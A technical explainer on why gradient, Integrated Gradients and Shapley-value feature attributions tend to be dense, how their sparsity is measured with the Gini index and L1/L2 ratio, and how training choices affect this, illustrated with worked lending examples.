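# Why Shapley and gradient attributions are dense, and how regularising the model makes explanations sparse

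## Feature attributions and how their sparsity is measured

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. Widely used methods for computing these numbers include gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. On a model with hundreds of inputs, these methods usually produce hundreds of non-zero numbers, a dense explanation that people struggle to read. In a sparse explanation, only a few features have non-negligible values. An analyst can shorten a dense explanation after computing it, or a developer can train the model to use few features to begin with, for instance with L1 regularisation, a training penalty that drives some of the model's weights to exactly zero.

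Part of the demand for explanations comes from regulators. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and to the adverse action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in which lenders tell applicants why they were turned down. Suppose a lender's model scores applications from five features: income, savings, debts, years in the current job and age of the oldest bank account. The average applicant scores 60 and one applicant scores 70. An attribution splits the ten extra points among the five features, perhaps eight for income, two for savings and nothing for the rest. An entry can also be negative, for example if large debts lowered the score.

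The model is a function $f$ that takes $p$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$, and returns one number. The attribution is a vector of $p$ numbers, $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p)$.

The average applicant serves here as the baseline, the reference input that represents a feature's absence. A distribution of inputs can also be used. Income's contribution is defined only relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the explanation considerably. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model that includes gender as a feature, using a baseline of all zeros. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0, but if they are coded as 1, an equivalent model gives it an attribution of −10. With the average person as the baseline, both codings give the same attribution.

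### Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value

The plain gradient is the simplest of these attributions and needs no baseline:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for feature $i$ is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Its size depends on the feature's unit. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the gradient for income becomes a thousand times larger for the same applicant. The gradient also depends only on how the function behaves near $x$. Suppose the score rises with income up to a ceiling and then stays flat, as in $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. For an applicant with an income of 2, the gradient is zero, even though increasing income from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.

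Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a function of exactly this shape to argue against the plain gradient. Their alternative is Integrated Gradients (IG). With $x'$ for the baseline, its formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

IG averages the feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the income example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½ and income changes by 2, so IG attributes the full rise of 1 to income. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5%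 of the integral.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the extra profit that he or she brings, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there. For a model, the features take the place of the employees. Write $N$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in a subset $S$ are present. Then

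$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the prediction when $i$ is added, over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The fraction is the proportion of these orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Five features have 120 orders and 32 subsets.

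The interventional Shapley value is computed by filling in absent features from a baseline, without accounting for their correlation with the present features. The conditional Shapley value is computed by filling them in from their distribution given the present features, so it can be nonzero for a feature that the model never uses.

IG and the Shapley value can disagree about which attributions are zero, even for the same prediction and baseline on a model with two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, which in lending could be a loan capped at the lower of an income limit and a collateral limit. Let the income limit be 1, the collateral limit 3, and the baseline 0 for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to these values, the loan equals the income limit, so IG gives income 1 and collateral 0. The loan stays at zero until both limits have been raised,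 so the Shapley value credits the whole loan to whichever limit is raised last. Each is last in half of the orders and therefore gets ½.

### Completeness, the dummy axiom and SHAP

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The Shapley literature calls this rule efficiency. It makes the applicant's five numbers sum to ten points. IG and the Shapley value satisfy it, but the plain gradient does not. A two-feature model from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), $f = x_1 x_2$, shows the difference. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the prediction rises by 1. IG and the Shapley value both give (½, ½), while the gradient at the input is (1, 1), which sums to 2. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), IG gives (0, 1), since only the second feature now differs from its reference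 value. Completeness constrains only the signed total, so attributions of +50 and −40 would also satisfy it when the total is ten.

Under the dummy axiom, a feature that the model never uses gets an attribution of exactly zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines such a feature as one that can change without changing the prediction, whatever values the other features have. The gradient, IG and the interventional Shapley value all satisfy the axiom. However, a feature that the model does use can also get a zero. In the loan-cap example, IG gave the collateral limit a zero, even though a limit below 1 would have shrunk the loan.

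Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, reaching more than a billion at 30 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is a family of tools that estimate Shapley values, most of them without evaluating every subset.

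KernelSHAP, the member of the family that works on any model, turns the task into a weighted regression over sampled feature subsets. It draws subsets, computes the prediction for each with the remaining features absent, and fits a linear function with one 0-or-1 variable per feature, where 1 means present. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. A subset of size $s$ gets the weight

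$$\frac{p - 1}{\binom{p}{s}\, s\,(p - s)}$$

With five features, the weight is 0.2 for each subset of one or four features and about 0.07 for each subset of two or three. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to match the predictions for those two sets exactly, which ensures completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression recovers the exact Shapley values when it covers all subsets.

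### Four measures of sparsity

Every measure below uses the absolute values of the attributions, because a feature that lowers a score by eight points is as large a part of the explanation as one that raises it by eight.

The number of non-zero entries is the most literal measure. The share of the top $k$ is the sum of the $k$ largest absolute attributions divided by the sum of all of them. The L1/L2 ratio divides the sum of absolute values by the square root of the sum of squares:

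$$\frac{\|\phi\|_1}{\|\phi\|_2} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}}$$

The $L_1/L_2$ ratio runs from 1, when one feature has all the attribution, to $\sqrt{p}$, when all $p$ features have equal shares, so a lower ratio means a sparser attribution. If $m$ features share the total equally and the rest have none, the ratio is $\sqrt{m}$, so its square works as an effective number of features. *Accelerated Schemes for the $L_1/L_2$ Minimization* (2019) recommends the ratio as a substitute for the non-zero count because it has no parameter to set and doesn't change when every entry is multiplied by the same positive factor.

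The Gini index began in economics as a measure of unequal wealth. Sort the absolute attributions from smallest to largest and write $|\phi|_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th of them. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the formula as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{|\phi|_{(j)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{p - j + \tfrac{1}{2}}{p}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all entries are equal and rises towards 1 as one entry makes up more of the total. Its maximum for $p$ features is $1 - 1/p$, or 0.8 for five features.

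Two lenders' models could both score the applicant ten points above the baseline, the first with attributions of (8, 2, 0, 0, 0) and the second with (2, 2, 2, 2, 2).

| Measure | Concentrated: (8, 2, 0, 0, 0) | Even: (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | 2 | 5 |
| Share of the top two | 100% | 40% |
| L1/L2 ratio | 1.21 | 2.24 |
| Gini index | 0.72 | 0 |

Both vectors have an absolute sum of 10. The square root of the sum of squares is √68, about 8.25, for the concentrated vector and √20, about 4.47, for the even one, which gives the two ratios. For the Gini index with five features, the entries are sorted from smallest to largest and get the weights 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. In the concentrated vector, the two non-zero entries are 0.2 and 0.8 of the total, so the weighted sum is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.72. In the even vector, every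 entry is 0.2 of the total, so the weighted sum is 0.5 and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

Researchers have largely settled on the Gini index to measure the sparsity of attributions. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met all six. One criterion is that sparsity should fall when value moves from a large entry to a small one. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the index to attributions from IG and DeepSHAP, the SHAP tool for neural networks. *H-Sets* (2026) uses the same formula for image classifiers, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses it as a penalty in the training loss.

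However, the index has a weakness as a measure of explanation length, because one of those criteria requires it to stay the same when every entry of a vector is copied. An attribution with two non-zero entries out of five and another with twenty out of fifty can both score 0.72, although the second gives the reader ten times as many features to take in. Hurley and Rickard concede that this criterion is arguable for some applications. The index also rises when unused features are added. The pair (8, 2) scores 0.30 on its own, but adding three zeros raises the score to 0.72, while the L1/L2 ratio stays at 1.21. Gini values are therefore safest to compare between models with the same inputs, and alongside a count of non-zero entries.

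Even then, a high score can come largely from the data. Chalasani and colleagues note that most of the area in MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, is black, so an ordinary model can already score well on it. They therefore report how far a training method raises the index above the ordinary model's. Plain gradients need a further precaution, because changing one feature's unit rescales only that feature's entry, which changes every measure except the non-zero count.

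### Small and exactly zero

Chalasani and colleagues call an attribution sparse when irrelevant and weakly relevant features have "negligible" values. This definition concerns the size of the values, so a model that uses every feature can still meet it. Suppose the first lender's model used the last three features slightly, giving attributions of (7.7, 2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The top two features' share of the total (97%), the L1/L2 ratio (1.26) and the Gini index (0.68) would all be close to their values for the concentrated vector, but the non-zero count would be five, the same as for the even vector.

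In signal processing, Hurley and Rickard reject the non-zero count for noisy data because it treats a tiny value like a large one. *Solve-Select-Scale* (2016) gives the example of a signal with 500 entries, 300 of them non-zero. A little noise raises the count to 500, while the square of the L1/L2 ratio rises only from 190 to 210. A common fix is to count only the entries above a threshold. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) does this for text, reporting the share of words whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value. The result then depends on the threshold. For the vector above, a threshold of 0.5 points gives two features and a threshold of 0.05 gives five.

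A small attribution can be the result of sampling error in KernelSHAP when the exact Shapley value is zero, or it can be the correct value for a feature that the model does use. If the model never uses the age of the oldest account, the lender can tell the applicant that it plays no part in anyone's score. An attribution of 0.1 lets the lender say only that the account's age made little difference for this applicant, measured against this baseline. The same model could give that feature a much larger attribution for someone who opened a first account last month.

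## Why Shapley values give almost every feature a share

A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average over subsets of the other features. It is exactly zero if every term in the average is zero, or if the positive terms happen to cancel the negative ones. For an interventional Shapley value with a single baseline, each term compares two predictions:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f\big(x_{S \cup \{i\}},\, x'_{\text{rest}}\big) - f\big(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

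Both predictions use hybrid inputs, which take the applicant's values for the present features and the baseline's values for the rest. The two hybrids differ only in feature $i$. If the model never uses that feature, the predictions are equal for every subset and the attribution is zero, as the dummy axiom requires. The predictions are also equal if the applicant's value matches the baseline's, because the two hybrids are then identical. An applicant with exactly average savings gets zero attribution for savings, even if the model depends heavily on them.

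Thresholds make such zeros a little more common. If a model uses income only to check whether it is above $20,000, and both the applicant and the baseline are above it, income gets a zero. But analysts often average over many baselines, and a single baseline below $20,000 is usually enough to give income a share.

Every subset has a positive weight, so a feature that changes the score in even one comparison gets a non-zero attribution unless its effects in other comparisons cancel that change exactly. With five features, 16 subsets can come before a given feature, and their weights lie between 1/30 and 1/5. Suppose the age of the oldest account matters in only one of the 16 comparisons: it adds 3 points when income and debts are present and the other two features are absent. That comparison has a weight of 1/30, so the account's age gets an attribution of 0.1. For the attribution to be zero,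 the account's age would also have to lower the score in other comparisons by a weighted total of exactly 0.1, which is impossible for a feature that only ever raises the score.

### Linear models

In a linear model the terms never cancel, because they are all the same. Let $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ and let $\mu_j$ be the average of feature $j$ over the baseline distribution. With the features in $S$ present, the prediction is

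$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \mu_j$$

Adding feature $i$ replaces $\beta_i \mu_i$ with $\beta_i x_i$ and leaves everything else as it was. The difference is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ for every subset, and since the weights sum to 1,

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives this formula for independent features. The formula also holds for interventional Shapley values when features are correlated, because these values don't account for correlation.

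Every non-zero coefficient therefore gives a non-zero attribution, unless the applicant's value for that feature is exactly average. If the lender's model adds 0.4 points per thousand dollars of income, an applicant who earns $20,000 more than average gets 8 points for income. If it adds 0.01 points per month of account age, an applicant whose oldest account is ten months older than average gets 0.1 points for account age, which is small but still appears in the explanation.

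The problem is worse for yes-or-no features. Suppose 30% of applicants own their home, and the model codes owners as 1 and everyone else as 0. The average is 0.3, which no applicant has, so home ownership gets a non-zero attribution for everyone. If a developer codes the applicant's region as 50 such columns, the explanation can have 50 non-zero entries, 49 of them for regions where the applicant doesn't live.

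Sundararajan and Najmi trained a lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. Only three coefficients were non-zero: 399 for body mass index, 291 for one blood serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. The other seven features get an interventional Shapley value of exactly zero for every patient, although conditional Shapley values give them a share. Blood pressure gets a non-zero attribution for almost every patient. For someone equally far above average on blood pressure and body mass index, the attribution to blood pressure is about 1/81 of the attribution to body mass index.

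### Rules that combine features

Suppose a lender approves only applicants who pass all of $k$ checks. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and the baseline fails every check. For an applicant who passes them all, $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains all $k$ checks and 0 otherwise. As in the loan-cap example, the check added last gets all the credit. Each check comes last in $1/k$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $1/k$. With 20 checks, the explanation has 20 entries of 0.05 and a Gini index of 0.

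If a lender approves anyone who passes at least one check, the same applicant gets the same explanation. The credit now goes to whichever check comes first, and each check again comes first in $1/k$ of the orders. Naming any one of the 20 checks would be enough to explain this approval.

The equal split also hides differences in size. Kumar and colleagues show that for a product of independent features with mean zero, every feature gets the same share of the prediction regardless of its value. With inputs of 10, 2 and 0.1, the product is 2 and each feature gets 2/3, although the largest input is 100 times the smallest.

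Part of this density comes from averaging over feature orders. Sundararajan and Najmi take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with all three inputs at 1 and add the features in one fixed order. The attribution is then (0, 0, 1) instead of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This is as sparse as possible and still satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom, but the choice of order alone decides which feature gets the credit. Shapley's symmetry axiom rules this out by requiring equal attributions for features with interchangeable roles, which makes the explanation longer.

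When a model has branches, Shapley values can even give credit to a feature that played no part in the prediction. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, $x_2$ be 1 if the guarantor has a clean credit record, and $x_3$ be 1 if the applicant has savings. The model returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise. It predicts 1 for an applicant with all three, (1, 1, 1), and 0 for the baseline, (0, 0, 0).

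| Present features | Hybrid input | Model returns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | $x_3$ | 0 |
| Guarantor | (1, 0, 0) | $x_2$ | 0 |
| Record | (0, 1, 0) | $x_3$ | 0 |
| Savings | (0, 0, 1) | $x_3$ | 1 |
| Guarantor, record | (1, 1, 0) | $x_2$ | 1 |
| Guarantor, savings | (1, 0, 1) | $x_2$ | 0 |
| Record, savings | (0, 1, 1) | $x_3$ | 1 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | $x_2$ | 1 |

With three features, a comparison has a weight of 1/3 if none or both of the other features are already present, and 1/6 if one of them is. The three Shapley values are

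$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac16(1) + \tfrac16(-1) + \tfrac13(0) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac16(1) + \tfrac16(0) + \tfrac13(1) = \tfrac12$$

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13(1) + \tfrac16(0) + \tfrac16(1) + \tfrac13(0) = \tfrac12$$

Savings get half of the credit, although the model ignores savings for anyone with a guarantor. The credit comes from hybrids without a guarantor, where savings determine the outcome. Having a guarantor determines which of the other two features the model uses, but it gets zero credit because its effects cancel exactly. Adding a guarantor raises the prediction by 1 when only the clean record is present and lowers it by 1 when only the savings are.

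Some of these hybrids could never exist. In (0, 1, 0), the applicant has no guarantor, but the guarantor has a clean record. A third of the credit for savings comes from the comparison that starts from this input. Kumar and colleagues raise the same problem for a model with features $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3$. During training, $x_3$ always equals $x_1x_2$. The hybrids break that rule, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike any in its data. They also cite Slack and co-authors, who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the hybrids, so that the KernelSHAP explanations made them look fair.

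Decision trees consist of many such branches. A tree with six levels of splits checks at most six features for any one applicant, but it can contain 63 splits. A hybrid can follow a branch that the applicant's own data would never reach, and the features on that branch can then get a share of the credit.

### What happens as the number of features grows

The formula for linear models makes it possible to calculate how an explanation changes with the number of features. Suppose a model uses $p$ independent features, and each contribution $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ follows a normal distribution across applicants, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attributions then look roughly like this:

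| Features used | Typical net effect | Sum of absolute values | Share of the five largest | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 76% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 800 | 2% | 0.41 |

The net effect is the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p}$, because independent contributions partly offset each other. The sum of absolute values grows in proportion to $p$, since each entry adds $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, on average. With 100 features, if an applicant scores 10 points above average, the absolute values in the explanation sum to about 80 points, some 45 up and 35 down. The five largest entries make up a seventh of that total.

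The Gini index hardly changes as the number of features grows from 10 to 1,000, but the effective number of features (the squared L1/L2 ratio) rises from about 7 to about 640.

The 14% figure rests on an unfavourable assumption, that all features have equal spreads. If the standard deviations fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the five features with the widest spread would account for about 44% of the expected sum at $p = 100$. The other 95 features would still account for more than half of the explanation.

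Only features that the model uses count towards $p$ in this calculation. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves that adding any number of unused features leaves the Shapley values of the others unchanged. If a model has 1,000 inputs but uses only ten, its explanation is the one in the table's top row, plus 990 zeros.

### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

Those 990 zeros can become nonzero when an analyst estimates the Shapley values instead of computing them exactly, depending on the estimator. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) gives the formulas for two common estimators. Shapley sampling draws random feature orders and averages the differences $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. Every difference is zero for an unused feature, so its estimate is exactly zero however few orders the method draws. KernelSHAP fits the coefficients of all features at once,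 so an unused feature's coefficient depends on the whole sample, including the effects of the other features, and can be nonzero.

A model with three inputs is enough to show the error. Take $f = x_1 x_2$, with $x_3$ unused, the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. The exact Shapley values are (½, ½, 0). Besides the empty set and the full set, there are six subsets, all with equal weight in the regression. Their values are all 0, except for $\{1, 2\}$, which has a value of 1. Fitting all six gives the exact answer. If the sample happens to miss $\{2, 3\}$, KernelSHAP minimises

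$$\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2 + 2\phi_3^2 + (1 - \phi_2)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 1$$

The solution is (¼, ⅝, ⅛), so the unused feature, $x_3$, gets an eighth of the credit. This happens because no linear function can exactly fit the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. When the regression includes all six subsets, the fitting errors balance out and $x_3$ gets no credit, but they no longer balance when a subset is missing. In this example, drawing each subset together with its complement would fix the problem, because any two of the three complementary pairs give the exact Shapley values.

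If the model is linear, there is no misfit, and unused features get exact zeros once the sample contains enough different subsets. For models with interactions, the error shrinks as the sample grows, but 100 features have about $10^{30}$ subsets, so the sample is never close to complete. Chen and colleagues' survey of estimators lists KernelSHAP among the methods whose results vary from run to run. LinearSHAP, for linear models, and Interventional TreeSHAP, for decision trees, do not vary this way. An analyst who has to use KernelSHAP can repeat it with fresh samples. An attribution that keeps changing sign is probably sampling error, though a very small real contribution can look the same.

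### The charge that SHAP credits irrelevant features

Since 2023, the computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors have argued that even exact Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a recent version of the argument. Their standard of comparison comes from logic. A set of features $X$ is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take:

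$$\text{for every input } z: \quad z_X = x_X \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For models with numerical outputs, the analyst chooses a tolerance within which two predictions count as the same.

One of their examples has two yes-or-no features. The model returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it returns 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$. For the input (1, 1) the prediction is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees it, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The baseline distribution makes all four inputs equally likely. The average prediction is then 3/4 with no features present, 1 with $x_1$, 5/4 with $x_2$, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

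$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

Shapley values give all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to the relevant one. The two features are independent here, so interventional and conditional Shapley values are equal, and switching variants wouldn't help.

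*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends this result beyond small classifiers to regression models that are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a small change in the input can change the output only by a proportionally small amount. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that a minimal set of changes that turns an input into an adversarial example, one that changes a classifier's prediction, never includes an irrelevant feature. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

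Much of the dispute is about which features the dummy axiom covers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes earlier work in which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. In the example, $x_2$ has no influence on the prediction when $x_1 = 1$. But the axiom covers only features that the model never uses, and the model uses $x_2$ when $x_1 = 0$.

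Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values are meant to answer a different question. Even Kumar and colleagues, who criticise Shapley values, describe them as answers to the question of why the prediction is $f(x)$ and not the average prediction. In the example, the prediction is 1 and the average is 3/4. Setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if $x_2$ is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if $x_2$ is known to be 1. These changes cancel when averaged, so $x_1$ contributes nothing to the difference of 1/4. Chen and co-authors responded similarly to earlier criticisms in 2020. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), their defence was that users have to work out which kind of Shapley value suits their problem, but the general approach is sound.

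Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two measures can't be compared, and answer that irrelevant features should count as having no importance. Their counterexamples can't settle whether "importance" ought to mean that. But they do show that a reader can be badly wrong to take a Shapley value of zero to mean that a feature had nothing to do with the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven data sets by measuring how far the rankings of the top features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, but their averages range from 0 on MNIST's handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree on the Iris flower data. Low overlap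 shows that the two scores differ, but not which one serves a reader better. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining the answers to database queries, suggests other Shapley-based measures as remedies for the same drawbacks.

In the two-feature example, the new score gives (1, 0), which is as sparse as possible, but it doesn't shorten explanations in general. For the lender with $k$ compulsory checks, only the full set is sufficient, so each check still gets $1/k$. In the guarantor example, the guarantor and the clean record are sufficient together, but so are the clean record and the savings, because the model returns 1 with or without a guarantor. All three features are therefore relevant, including the savings, which the model didn't use. The new scores are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), with no zeros, whereas the ordinary Shapley values had one.

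The two approaches always agree about a feature the model never uses. No abductive explanation contains it, and its interventional Shapley value is zero for every applicant and baseline.

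## Why gradients and Integrated Gradients are dense

The gradient and IG also give exactly zero to a feature that the model never uses. But ordinary training almost never produces a neural network that ignores a feature completely, and the formula for the gradient shows why.

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function to the total. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$. It leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a unit is either on or off for a given input. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs.

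### The gradient as a product of matrices

Write $W^l$ for the weights of layer $l$, with one row per unit. Write $D^l(x)$ for the layer's mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on for the input $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is off. Let $a$ be the output weights. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) writes a ReLU network without biases as a product of these matrices. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, it is

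$$f(x) = a^\top D^L(x)\, W^L \cdots D^1(x)\, W^1 x$$

A small enough change in the input switches no unit on or off, so the masks stay fixed and the network behaves like a linear function. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = (W^1)^\top D^1(x)\, (W^2)^\top D^2(x) \cdots (W^L)^\top D^L(x)\, a$$

Biases affect which units are on but don't change this formula. *LipBaB* (2021) notes that the gradient is the same at all points with the same pattern of on and off units.

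Only $W^1$ is in direct contact with the features. If $g(x)$ stands for everything to the right of $(W^1)^\top$, the gradient for feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k W^1_{ki}\, g_k(x)$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is the rate at which the prediction changes with the total of unit $k$, and it is zero if the unit is off. The masks switch off hidden units, but each unit that stays on still has a weight for every feature. If 50 of 100 first-layer units are on, every feature has 50 terms in its sum. A feature's gradient is zero only if its weights for those units are all zero or the terms cancel exactly. In practice, a feature has a zero gradient for every input only if its whole column in $W^1$ is zero.

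Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, are a partial exception. Each first-layer unit receives only a small square of pixels, so all the units that receive a given pixel can be off at once. But the network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so training can't set the first-layer weights for one uninformative pixel to zero without also setting them to zero everywhere else.

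### A network with two hidden units

An example network has three features, two hidden units and no biases. The first unit has weights (1.0, 0.3, −0.2), the second has (−0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and the output weights are 2 and 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the units' weighted sums are 1.1 and 0.2, so both units are on and the prediction is 2 × 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.4. For the input (2, 1, 1), the second unit's sum falls to −0.3, so it switches off.

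| Input | Units on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Both | (1.5, 1.0, −0.1) |
| (2, 1, 1) | First only | (2.0, 0.6, −0.4) |

Half of the hidden layer is off for the second input, but the gradient still has no zeros. The third feature's entry becomes four times as large in magnitude, because the second unit no longer offsets most of the first unit's −0.4. If the second unit's weight for this feature were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the feature's gradient would be zero at (1, 1, 1), but it would return to −0.4 when the second unit switched off.

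### Why training leaves no column at zero

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, starts from random weights and changes each one in small steps that reduce the loss, the measure of error on the training data:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

The step size is $\eta$. The random starting values come from a continuous distribution, so none is exactly zero. A weight may pass through zero during training, but the rule does not make it stop there.

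Starting a weight at zero wouldn't keep it there either. For one-layer models, Chalasani and colleagues derive that a single step moves such a weight, on average, by an amount proportional to the association between the feature and the label, $\mathbb{E}(x_i y)$. A pure noise feature has no association with the label in the population, but it almost always has some in the training set, and training fits it like any other. With 1,000 examples, labels of ±1 and a feature with standard deviation 1, this chance association typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. Chalasani and colleagues add that ordinary training can leave many weakly relevant features with sizeable weights.

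Many developers also use weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. At every step it shrinks each weight by a fixed proportion:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Weight decay pulls a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight gets smaller. In a linear model with squared-error loss, suppose a standardised feature is uncorrelated with the others and its association with the target is $c$. Training minimises $\tfrac12(w - c)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda w^2$, which gives $w = c/(1 + \lambda)$. For a noise feature with $c = 0.03$, setting $\lambda = 1$ halves the weight to 0.015. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weight further, but no finite $\lambda$ makes it zero, so the feature stays in the model and in every explanation.

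### What IG collects along the path

IG averages the gradients of all the regions that the line from baseline to input crosses. Suppose the baseline in the two-unit network is (1, 2, 0) and the input is (2, 1, 1). The first unit is on throughout. The second unit's total falls from 0.3 to −0.3, so it is on for the first half of the line and off for the second. The average gradient is therefore halfway between the two rows of the table, at (1.75, 0.8, −0.25). Multiplying it by the changes in the features, (1, −1, 1), gives attributions of (1.75, −0.8, −0.25). They sum to 0.7, the difference between the prediction of 4.2 at the input and 3.5 at the baseline. A feature that changes gets an attribution of zero only if its gradient is zero along the whole line or cancels exactly over it.

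As a result, IG can credit a feature that has no effect near the input. IG can be applied to the guarantor model if the model returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_3$ (savings) otherwise. At (1, 1, 1), the gradient is (0, 1, 0). The first half of the line from (0, 0, 0) lies in the region where the model returns savings, so IG is (0, ½, ½), the same as the Shapley values. If the model switched at 0.9 instead, IG would be (0, 0.1, 0.9). Both versions make the same predictions for every real applicant, because an applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't.

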